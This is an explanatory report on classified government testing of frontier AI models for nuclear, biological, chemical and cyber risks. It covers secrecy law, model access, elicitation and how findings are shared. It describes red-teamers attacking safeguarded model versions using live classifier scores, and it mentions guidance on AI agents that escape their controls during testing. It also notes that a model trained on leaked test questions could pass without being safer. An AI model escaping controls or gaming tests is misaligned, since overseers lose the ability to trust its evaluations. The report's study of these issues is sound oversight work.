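# Classified national-security testing of frontier AI models by government laboratories

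## What classified testing is and who carries it out

In April 2024, specialists at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's commercial chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret computer system. They wanted to know whether the model would help someone develop a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in a Top Secret setting before.

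In classified testing, the questions, the answer key, the setting or the results are government secrets. Most testing of AI models is unclassified. Companies test their own products, and academics and independent firms publish test sets that anyone can run. Governments use classified testing when a tester has to know something secret to write a good question or recognise a dangerous answer. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Anthropic says a private company has trouble evaluating this risk alone because weapons information is sensitive. A company that is not allowed to see the correct answer cannot tell how close its model has come to it.

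A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Claude 3 Sonnet was one in 2024 but is not now. An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. A computer can often score them without help. Red-teaming is slower and less structured, with experts trying to get the model to produce harmful help or behaviour and changing their approach as they learn what works.

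Both methods are often used to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as help beyond what the user already knows. A model that recites a textbook, for example, gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Measuring uplift directly requires watching people attempt a task, some with the model and some without. Evaluators can't let people attempt a full weapons task, so they use parts of the task or substitutes. The method is not settled. The US standards agency NIST published draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on 24 November 2026, and is taking comments until 22 February.

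The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official communications. According to the National Law Review, the new term for now covers exactly the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI. In a US document from the autumn of 2026, "SI systems" therefore means ordinary AI models and does not imply that they surpass human beings.

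Private assurance is the testing or auditing of models by firms and non-profits outside government. It overlaps with official work. For example, the 600-question chemistry benchmark reported by FedScoop came from the company Scale AI under a research agreement with NIST, and the government chose the subject.

### Levels, clearances and need-to-know

The US government classifies information by the harm that a leak could do. Under the executive order that has governed the system since 2009, an official marks information Confidential if disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave". (Nuclear-weapons information comes under a separate law and has its own label, Restricted Data.) A clearance is official permission, granted after a background investigation, to handle information up to a given level. A firm that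 wants to do classified work needs a facility clearance as well. A person with a clearance must also have a need-to-know, which means that whoever controls the information has determined that the person requires it for a particular government task. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on radar, for example, has no right to see nuclear test questions. Agencies also approve each computer system for a certain level and keep anything more sensitive off it. Because of these rules, the engineers who know an AI model best may have no right to see the questions it was tested on. Merve Hickok, a critic of the newest US arrangements, adds in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that developers without a clearance may not even learn how their own model scored.

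### The bodies and what each contributes

NNSA contributes knowledge of how nuclear weapons work, which exists almost nowhere else. Its staff and the Department of Energy's national laboratories have this knowledge because laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the weapons. They also have buildings and computers in which people are allowed to discuss the subject. Wendin Smith, then the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that this expertise made the agency "uniquely situated" to support evaluations of this kind. Most of the laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore, are federally funded research and development centres, which the government sponsors and private contractors run, so many of the people who do the government's most secret technical work are employed by a company or a non-profit.

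The AI testing centre at NIST began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report uses "CAISI" throughout. CAISI contributes skill in measurement and a standing relationship with the companies, as their main point of contact in the US government. According to NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its task is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, a limit that news reports tend to miss. The page gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, and leaves out nuclear weapons, which NNSA handles. For work beyond its remit, CAISI coordinates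 with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies.

The centre is also small. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that it is allocated $10 million a year and has no permanent director. One director lasted only days in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. In May, the centre still had no permanent basis in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

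The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US Department of Defense's signals-intelligence agency. It breaks into foreign computer systems and defends American ones, so it can judge whether a model's hacking skill would matter against a real target. Its specialist AI unit was founded as the AI Security Center. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* now calls it the Super Intelligence Security Center and describes guidance that the unit issued in October 2026 with CAISI and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. The guidance covers AI agents that escape their controls during training or testing, which is a risk in both classified and unclassified tests of capable models.

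No one of these bodies has every kind of expert, and a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) exists to bring them together. The AI Safety Institute set it up on 20 November 2024 and took the chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the department's chief digital and AI office;
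- the Energy Department, with ten of the laboratories it sponsors;
- Homeland Security, with its cyber-defence agency CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies took part in TRAINS. Members develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises on subjects from nuclear and biological security to critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) sent two representatives. One of them, Nathan Hodas, said in an announcement by PNNL (2024) that the group could explore the strengths and weaknesses of new AI to work out which safeguards it might need. TRAINS is best understood as a way for departments to lend each other experts and equipment, and it has no published power to hold back a model.

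The United Kingdom concentrates more of this work in a single body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is part of the science and technology ministry. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its own technical staff test models for chemical, biological and cyber risks, but it relies on partners for secret knowledge. When ministers announced the new name, they singled out the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. The British institute has about eight times as much money a year as the American one, according to an Associated Press comparison. The two institutes have also worked together, according to NIST.

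### From the first orders to the agreements of 2026

President Biden made the first assignments in an executive order of October 2023, which told the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating whether AI models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological hazards and imposed testing and reporting duties on developers. A year later, he issued a national security memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. By then, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was already testing Claude, and Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in August 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute test their models for national-security risks before release.

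The change of government put the testing partnerships in doubt. Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters, and two months earlier Axios had asked whether the partnerships would outlast the transition. They continued under the new administration, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI the lead in assessing models for national-security risks. The centre later renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the plan.

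On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let the centre evaluate models before their public release and continue assessing them afterwards. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model is able to do, including things it would normally refuse. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements also "support testing in classified environments".

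NIST committed only to agreements that allow testing in classified environments, and did not specify who would run the tests. Nextgov/FCW overstated this in *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, reporting that the models "will be tested in classified environments". Because CAISI's own remit is unclassified work, it will most likely bring in the models and leave the classified testing to agencies with cleared staff and approved computers.

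In the same announcement, NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That figure covers all the centre's evaluations under its work with developers, and NIST did not say how many were classified. The number of classified tests could be a handful or many, since NNSA and the NSA may run tests that CAISI does not count.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), which directed the NSA's director to decide, using a classified benchmark, which models have advanced hacking skills. A presidential memorandum on AI in the national security agencies followed within days. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that it called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and better protection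 of frontier models against foreign adversaries. By 4 August, the White House had settled the voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. In a little over two years, secret testing had grown from a pilot on one company's chatbot into a standing but still voluntary arrangement.

Private testing has grown alongside government testing. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord, also voluntary, that includes independent audits of frontier models. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role is left for government testers if the largest companies are encouraged to build their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models* quotes an earlier answer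 from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, that the government sees threats companies cannot see and has access to classified systems they do not possess. That is hard to dispute as a description of 2026, but governments can clear private staff and share secrets with them, as they have done in the weapons laboratories for decades. It is therefore an open question whether any part of this work can be done only by a state.

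## Which parts of a test are secret, and why

Whether a private firm could take over a test depends first on which parts of it the firm may lawfully see. A test of a model's weapons knowledge has five parts. The threat scenario describes an actor and its goal, such as a small group that has stolen nuclear material and wants to build a device. The questions cover pieces of that group's work, and the answer key gives the correct replies. The last two parts are the model's answers and the testers' conclusion about how much the model would help. Some of these parts can be secret while others are open. For example, a tester could ask a public chatbot an ordinary physics question and grade the reply against a secret key.

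Under the 2009 executive order, officials decide piece by piece what information needs protection, but Congress made that decision in advance for the whole subject of nuclear weapons.

### Restricted Data

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and replaced it in 1954. The Act created a category of information called Restricted Data. The definition, reprinted in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982), takes in "all data concerning" three subjects:

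- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which chiefly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The exception is data that the government has removed from the category. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, officials must from time to time release whatever they can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". They have released much of it, including most of what engineers need to run a civilian power reactor.

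Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified". Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the US rules, explains that information that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, without anyone having to classify it. This is true whoever produced it. A private citizen without a clearance could work out a weapons secret at home and then have no right to keep the notes. The Act forbids people to pass such an idea to anyone not authorised to receive it, but it doesn't forbid them to have it.

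Unlike Restricted Data, other information, such as an intelligence report that a foreign group is looking for a nerve agent, becomes classified only when someone with the authority decides that it meets the standard in the executive order. The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so it does not cover a chemistry student's thesis. Classification under the order can also expire on a set date, whereas Restricted Data stays secret until the Department of Energy decides otherwise.

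In practice, the Department of Energy decides whether new nuclear information should be secret. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the department's Director of Classification to consider whether releasing the information would cause undue risk. The department treats the information as secret during this review, but the director may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. If private people generated the information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make the decision. They must do so in writing, and the department must then publish a notice. According to Quist, a secretary first used this power on 26 June 2001, for SILEX, a laser method of separating isotopes.

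The Act and the regulations therefore differ on when a private discovery becomes secret. On the usual reading of the Act, it is secret at once, but the regulations require a signature from one of the department's two most senior officials. Quist doubted that the Act gives officials as much discretion as an earlier version of the regulations claimed. The difference has mattered little so far because few private people produce nuclear weapons secrets, but AI models could change that.

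### The Progressive case

For three decades the government controlled private nuclear information mostly through requests. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on uranium enrichment at the commission's request.

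In 1979 the Energy Department sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had drawn on public material and interviews with scientists and department employees. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, the government accepted that the underlying science was publicly available but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge had misgivings but granted a preliminary injunction, which temporarily banned publication while the case went on.

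The case never reached a final judgment. Others published essentially the same information, the government dropped its suit, and the court lifted the ban. When Quist wrote his history, this was still the only time the government had taken a noncompliant private party to court over Restricted Data.

The government therefore has one preliminary ruling in favor of the born-secret doctrine, and that ruling does not bind other courts. No appeals court has decided whether Congress can make a private author's own deductions secret. The case also exposed a practical weakness in the doctrine, because a ban on one magazine was useless once the information had appeared elsewhere.

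### When a model works out a secret

A language model can do what Morland did, but much faster. Suppose a company is testing its own model, and the model combines several published papers into a correct statement of a fact the government has kept secret for decades. Is that output Restricted Data, even though nobody stole or leaked anything?

Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University think it probably is. The Act has no exemption for independent discovery, and Morland's article was also a synthesis of public material. They also cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976, and say the government classified his work.

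The argument goes further for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that store what a model learned in training) anyone can download. If users can extract a nuclear secret from the weights, the weights may be Restricted Data. A company that keeps its weights private can filter what users see, so perhaps only the model's outputs would count as Restricted Data. No court has ruled on either idea.

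The company could reply that, under the department's own regulations, privately generated information is not Restricted Data until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary says so in writing. It would have a weaker argument if it said the facts were already on the internet, because under the Code of Federal Regulations an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information. Officials are supposed to consider whether a fact is so widely known that classifying it would make the system look unreasonable. That helps the company with facts that every physicist knows, but much less with a fact that a model has just put together for the first time.

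A crime under the Act would also require that the company intended to injure the United States by communicating Restricted Data, or had reason to believe that someone would use the data to do so. AI companies hardly intend such injury, but Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in the *Progressive* case largely inferred "reason to believe" from the danger of the article. Several developers have warned in public that their models may soon help with weapons, and a prosecutor could cite those warnings as evidence. That would be perverse, because it would penalise the companies that look hardest for the problem. The argument also rests on a single ruling that no higher court reviewed. The government would more likely use its milder powers under the Act, such as subpoenas and injunctions.

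The Constitution is a further obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with language models, and that a scheme for classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it is published. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher are discussing research papers. A working bomb design would meet that standard more easily than almost any other text, though an isolated fact about one component might not.

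The position of a private tester is just as unclear. A physicist without a clearance might read the model's answer and realise, from her own reasoning, that it must be right. Reading it was probably no offence, but sending the transcript to the developer or quoting it in a published report might be. Under the regulations, anyone with material that may contain Restricted Data must let the department review it before public release. But the physicist has never seen a classification guide, so she has to guess when the duty applies. Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to publish thresholds and give developers, especially smaller ones without contacts in Washington, a clear process to follow.

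Export control law has a similar gap. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with a specialist in the rules on military technical data. The testers asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without trying to get round safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that the rules would probably control. The responsible agencies had issued no authoritative guidance on whether such an answer counts as an export. The testers did not build anything to check the answers' accuracy, so they could not show that the instructions would work.

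### Applying the rules to a nuclear test

A threat scenario is secret when it draws on intelligence about what a real state or group is doing, but it can be open if its author invents it from public reports. Intelligence that concerns nuclear weapons starts out as Restricted Data. The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence can jointly move it into a separate category, Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information, so that intelligence agencies can handle it much like their other secrets.

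Questions can also reveal secrets. A detailed question about one property of one component can reveal that the property matters. The Code of Federal Regulations uses the term "association" for cases where two unclassified facts, combined in a particular way, make a classified statement. A question may therefore be secret even if all the information in it is public.

Most of the secrets are in the answer key, though not every nuclear answer is secret. The department presumes that six areas are secret, including detailed designs of nuclear explosives, the vulnerabilities of US weapons to sabotage, and the details of critical steps in producing nuclear material. It presumes that basic physics, the general effects of nuclear weapons, and general descriptions of those production processes are unclassified. A private firm can therefore write a good key on how uranium enrichment works in outline,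 but it has no lawful source for the critical details, where a would-be bomb-maker is most likely to get stuck and a model's help would matter most.

The model's answers are hard to classify in advance because nobody knows what they will contain. Under the regulations, people who generate material that may contain Restricted Data must protect it at the highest level it might need. A trained reviewer, who can be a contractor's employee, then compares it with the department's classification guides. If no guide covers the point, the question goes to the Office of Classification, which can take up to 90 days to make a new determination. In the meantime, everyone must treat the material as at least Secret. A test that produces thousands of answers could require a great deal of this review. Grading makes the answers more sensitive, because a wrong answer may be harmless alone, but a reader who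 learns that a weapons designer marked it wrong can narrow down the correct answer.

The conclusion is often the easiest part of a test to release. A finding that the model gives little help reveals almost nothing about weapons, but if the finding is that it gives useful help with a particular step, publishing it reveals which step is hard. When officials want to tell the public as much as possible, the regulations encourage them to put secret details in a separate addendum. Whether agencies publish even the harmless part depends more on policy than on nuclear law.

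### How a list of harmless facts becomes secret

The regulations distinguish association, where a few facts combine into a secret, from compilation, where a large number of unclassified items can become classified because of their "selection, arrangement, or completeness".

A benchmark is this kind of collection. Suppose that weapons experts write 500 questions and take every answer from an open library. A reader who came across one of them would learn nothing new. But the experts chose the 500 facts that matter and left out thousands that don't, so the full list works as a study guide. If the questions also follow the order of the work, the list starts to look like a plan.

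When a document is classified by compilation, its paragraphs are secret only in combination. The regulations do not allow portion marking for such documents, the usual practice of labelling each paragraph secret or not, because the labels would mislead. Officials therefore cannot simply black out half the list of questions and publish the rest. Testers who want to share some of their questions need a separate judgement about the smaller set. Because public information can become sensitive when combined, a private firm could also assemble a sensitive nuclear benchmark entirely from public sources without noticing when it became sensitive.

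### The answer-key problem

An evaluator without a clearance might ask a model how to carry out one step of a weapons process, then ask again in different words and get a conflicting answer. At most one of the two answers can be right.

She searches the published literature and finds either nothing or sources that disagree. She cannot settle the matter by experiment, because private people may not build nuclear weapons components. She could ask a friend who works at a weapons laboratory, but under the Code of Federal Regulations, people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature, since a comment alone can do damage. The regulations do not specify whether a chatbot's reply counts as open literature, but either way the friend would be confirming a secret to someone without a clearance. Even "I can't talk about that one"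 might be a hint. To get a clearance herself, she would need a government sponsor and a need-to-know.

More testing does not help a tester who doesn't know whether answer A or answer B is right. Suppose she asks the model 100 times and it gives A 90 times. The model reliably helps a bomb-maker if A is right and reliably misleads one if B is right, but her data are the same in both cases. She can measure how often the model refuses, how consistent it is and how confident it sounds, but she cannot measure whether its help is correct, which is what uplift depends on.

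If she prints both answers in her report, she may be publishing a nuclear secret next to a mistake. She cannot find out which is which, because the only people who know the secret are not allowed to confirm it to her.

Developers are in the same position with their own models, and Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* gives this as the company's reason for working with NNSA. Anthropic can still test the unclassified parts and use whatever officials agree to share, such as NNSA's list of nuclear risk indicators. OpenAI also works with the weapons laboratories, and has installed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers across the NNSA laboratories. OpenAI describes the purpose as scientific and technical research. Researchers who use a model every day on problems like these will learn a lot about its strengths,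 but this does not replace a test with a fixed scenario and an answer key.

### Biology, chemistry and cyber

Biologists and chemists publish most of their work, including some that a malicious reader could misuse. No law makes a dangerous fact about a pathogen secret as soon as it is discovered. When Quist wrote, the Atomic Energy Act and its predecessor were the only US statutes that had set up a programme for restricting information. The department's nuclear regulations list chemistry, biology and medicine among the basic sciences that officials should presume unclassified.

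In these fields, governments mainly classify defence work and threat assessments, such as what they know about which states and groups are seeking which agents. They classify some research on detectors, protective equipment and treatments because it would show an attacker where the defences are weak. In a biological test, then, the scenario and the conclusion are most likely to be secret. The questions and the answer key can often come from published papers. When two answers conflict, an evaluator without a clearance can look for further papers, ask a specialist who is free to reply, or in some cases pay a laboratory to try the step with a harmless substitute. These checks may be slow and expensive, but the law does not prevent them the way it does for nuclear weapons.

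A benchmark made from published biology can still be hazardous as a collection, and the executive order has a rule for classifying compilations. But the order does not cover information that the government neither owns nor controls. A company that writes such a benchmark for its own use should keep it secure, but if the company writes it for a government agency, the agency may classify it.

In cyber testing, the secrets include software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Private researchers usually follow a professional custom of keeping a new flaw quiet until the software's maker has fixed it, and the need for secrecy fades once users install the fix. Intelligence agencies may keep a flaw secret for longer so they can use it. They also classify their tools, their targets and what they know about how foreign networks respond to an attack.

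AI models now find such flaws themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model can discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and devise ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. It might well find a flaw that the NSA was already keeping secret. OpenAI would have no way of knowing, and its discovery would not become classified because an agency had found the flaw first, since the born-secret rule covers only nuclear information.

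An evaluator can also check most answers to cyber questions without a secret answer key, by running the attack against a copy of the software and seeing whether it gets in. But she cannot check how the attack would fare against a foreign military network, or how it compares with methods the NSA has never disclosed.

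## How a model is brought into a classified setting

A tester can't type secret questions into a public chatbot, because the text would go to the company's servers, where people without clearances could read it. NNSA avoided this in 2024 by working with Claude inside a Top Secret system. Such a test has five steps: the developer and the government reach an agreement, the developer provides a version of the model, engineers install it in an approved system, cleared testers test it there, and officials tell the developer as much as they can about the results.

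### The agreement

Testing agreements in the US are voluntary, so either side can end them. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered every US agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to AP's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The dispute was not about safety testing, but *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". A review that broad could easily include NNSA's own tests of Claude.

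Tom's Hardware reported that by May, Anthropic had renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI, while two lawsuits over its treatment by the government were still open. CAISI was arranging to test models that other parts of the government were removing. The contracts are formally separate, but testers who borrow a copy of a model that another office installed for its own work may lose it when that office's contract ends.

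Outsiders often can't see what the government and AI companies have agreed to. The White House discussed its voluntary framework for cyber tests with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to release the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Without the text, outsiders can't tell which version of a model a company should hand over or what the company gets in return.

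### Which version the testers get

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which makes it harder to find out what information the models could provide. If a model refuses 98 of 100 weapons questions, testers learn that its safeguards usually work against those wordings, but not whether it could have answered the questions it refused. This matters because a user may later find a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards), and a thief who copied the model could retrain it to stop refusing. Testers therefore ask for versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

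Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the two institutes versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences. They also received "helpful-only" versions, which follow instructions without refusing, and used them to score harmful answers precisely and to measure capability. Anthropic also shared prototypes of unreleased safeguards, internal documents on how the safeguards worked and where they had failed, and live scores from the classifiers that flag harmful conversations.

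Anthropic concluded that deeper access let the government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses. That is plausible, since a tester who sees the classifier's score after each attempt knows at once whether she is getting closer. But Anthropic gave no figures and reported no comparison with testers who had less access, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Much of what helped would also be hard to reproduce in a classified system, such as the daily contact between the company and the testers during critical phases.

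The version that testers receive may differ from the one the public gets. If a developer keeps training a model after handing over a copy, the copy may be weaker than the released model. A helpful-only version shows what the model can do, but not how hard an ordinary user would have to work to get the same help, so testers also need a version with its safeguards in place.

A copy without safeguards is also the most dangerous one to lose, and officials other than testers now have similar versions. Gold (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that OpenAI is offering versions with fewer guardrails to vetted users in federal, state and local government, to help them defend against hackers.

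### Weights and questions

A model's weights are its developer's most valuable secret. Anyone who copied them could run the model on their own computers without paying for it, and the developer could not monitor or stop its use. A rival could also avoid most of the cost of training such a model.

The government keeps its test questions secret because they can reveal classified information. Even if they revealed nothing, it would have a reason to keep them from developers, because a developer that had seen them could, deliberately or by accident, train its next model to refuse exactly those questions. The model would then pass the test without being any safer.

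Running a test requires the model's weights and the test questions to be on the same computers. If the model stays with the company, the government has to send its secrets there. Moving the model to a government system requires the company to trust officials not to copy the weights or use the model for something the company did not agree to. The government also has to trust the company, because officials can't easily tell whether the copy they received is as capable as the one on sale, and they may need the company's engineers to get it working.

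For nuclear tests, it is fairly clear that the model should be brought to the government, because the law leaves the government little room to share its questions, while a company is free to lend its weights. The answers would have to stay in the classified setting too if, as Zhang and Henderson argue, a model's output can be Restricted Data. Researchers are working on ways for two parties to run a test without showing each other their secrets. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI began working on this with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026.

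### Where the model runs

Officials have to approve, or accredit, any computer system that will hold secrets. Building such a system for a single test would be slow and expensive, so testers look for one that already exists.

Commercial cloud companies run some of these systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces Amazon's lead in this business to a 2013 partnership with the US intelligence agencies. Amazon says its cloud has handled classified work since 2014 and has been accredited for every US classification level since 2017. Axios reported that Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon to prepare Claude for government use. The Top Secret system in which NNSA tested Claude was therefore probably Amazon's, although Axios does not name the host. This arrangement benefited Anthropic by keeping its weights with a company it already worked with.

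A system accredited for Top Secret information needs separate approval before testers may enter Restricted Data. Axios reported the classification level of the system that NNSA used in 2024, but not whether it was approved for Restricted Data. If it was not, the testers could not have asked the model their most sensitive questions and would have had to check its replies against the answer key elsewhere.

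On 30 June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, also built with Amazon, for information that is both Secret and Restricted Data. It was the first cloud to receive "enterprise authorization" for such data, which appears to mean approval for the whole weapons complex rather than one site. The claim to be first is narrow, because NNSA had launched its fifth enterprise-wide cloud a year earlier, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA CIO Touts Agency’s Fifth Enterprise-Wide Cloud Environment* (2025), and Sandia Lab News (2025) describes a Secret cloud from Microsoft already in use across the complex.

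NNSA says the new cloud will connect its laboratories, plants and sites, and lists engineering, simulation and data analysis among its uses. It also plans to use the cloud for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. The announcement does not mention testing frontier models, but the cloud could remove an obstacle to such tests by letting specialists at different laboratories work with the same model and the same Restricted Data. NNSA has already tried AI in a classified cloud, paying Amazon $10 million for a pilot, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. Top Secret weapons data would still need a system with a higher approval.

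The government could also test a model on its own machine, in the same way that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on Venado. Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, quoted by van der Weij on the forum LessWrong, describes an OpenAI representative arriving with armed security and carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. Because the laboratory runs the machine, the company has less control over its weights than it would in a commercial cloud. OpenAI kept some oversight through its researchers with clearances, who were to review how the laboratories used the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*.

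In its later deal with the Pentagon, OpenAI chose to deploy its models through the cloud. A company statement quoted in mitú's *The United States government is mad that Anthropic won’t let them use* says OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and has security-cleared staff involved. Those terms suit a company selling a service, but testers who want a model without safeguards would have to negotiate different terms.

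The cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos also plan to host AI systems for intelligence and defence agencies, in data centres accredited as SCIFs, which are facilities built for the most closely held intelligence. Constantin (2026) reported the plan in July in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*.

### Why a model can look weaker than it is

Once cleared testers have access to the model, what they find depends partly on how well they use it. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model's best performance. It includes writing good instructions, giving the model time to reason, letting it try several times, and connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Without these, a model may fail at a task that a skilled user at home could get it to complete.

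Isolated systems make poor elicitation likely. The model can't look anything up on the public internet, and each extra tool may need its own security review. The developer's engineers without clearance can't watch the test and point out wrong settings.

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude worked on the Pentagon's classified networks more like a chatbot than like an agent that carries out long tasks on its own. It was available only in tightly controlled places, on top of existing software. According to the same article, users learn a model's quirks over months of trial and error. A tester who has just received a new model lacks that experience.

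This evidence concerns everyday military use rather than tests, and it includes no measurements. Testers could give a model more freedom than the Pentagon did. They could also measure the gap by giving the model the same unclassified questions inside and outside the isolated system. If it answered 40 of 100 correctly inside and 60 outside, the isolated setting would have cut its score by a third. Testers could not assume the same loss on classified questions, though, because a web search may help a great deal with published biology but hardly at all with unpublished facts.

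Poor elicitation nearly always makes a model look weaker. If an isolated model gives dangerous help, officials can be fairly confident that the same model with better tools would give at least as much. They learn much less from a poor result, because the model may have done badly only for lack of those tools. Testers can reduce this problem by loading a library of papers and the usual software into the system beforehand, and by getting security clearances for some of the developer's engineers so that they can help.

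### Getting the findings back

A developer that wants to fix a problem would like to see the exact question and the model's exact answer, but officials may be unable to release these after a test on nuclear topics. NNSA dealt with this by writing new material that it could share. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the agency developed a list of warning signs for dangerous conversations during a year of red-teaming, and Anthropic says NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to read it.

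Anthropic also had information it could not share, because it could not pass its users' conversations to a weapons agency. It therefore tested the filter it built from the list on invented conversations and sent NNSA the results to check. Anthropic says that working around the limits on what each organisation could share was harder than the technical work. The list helped Anthropic know what to look for in users' conversations, but it did not show which facts the model had got right. If officials can share only general findings, the developer may block too much or miss the real problem.

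### Tests that finish too late

NNSA started testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, when the model was already on sale. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet two months later. NNSA then switched to the new model and planned to continue testing until February 2025, about eight months after its release.

OpenAI's work with Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how long installation can take. When the two announced their agreement in January 2025, they planned to install OpenAI's o1 or another model in the same series, and the laboratory said that its Venado supercomputer would move to a classified network. Seven months later, at the end of August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 on that network. Some of that time went into moving the supercomputer.

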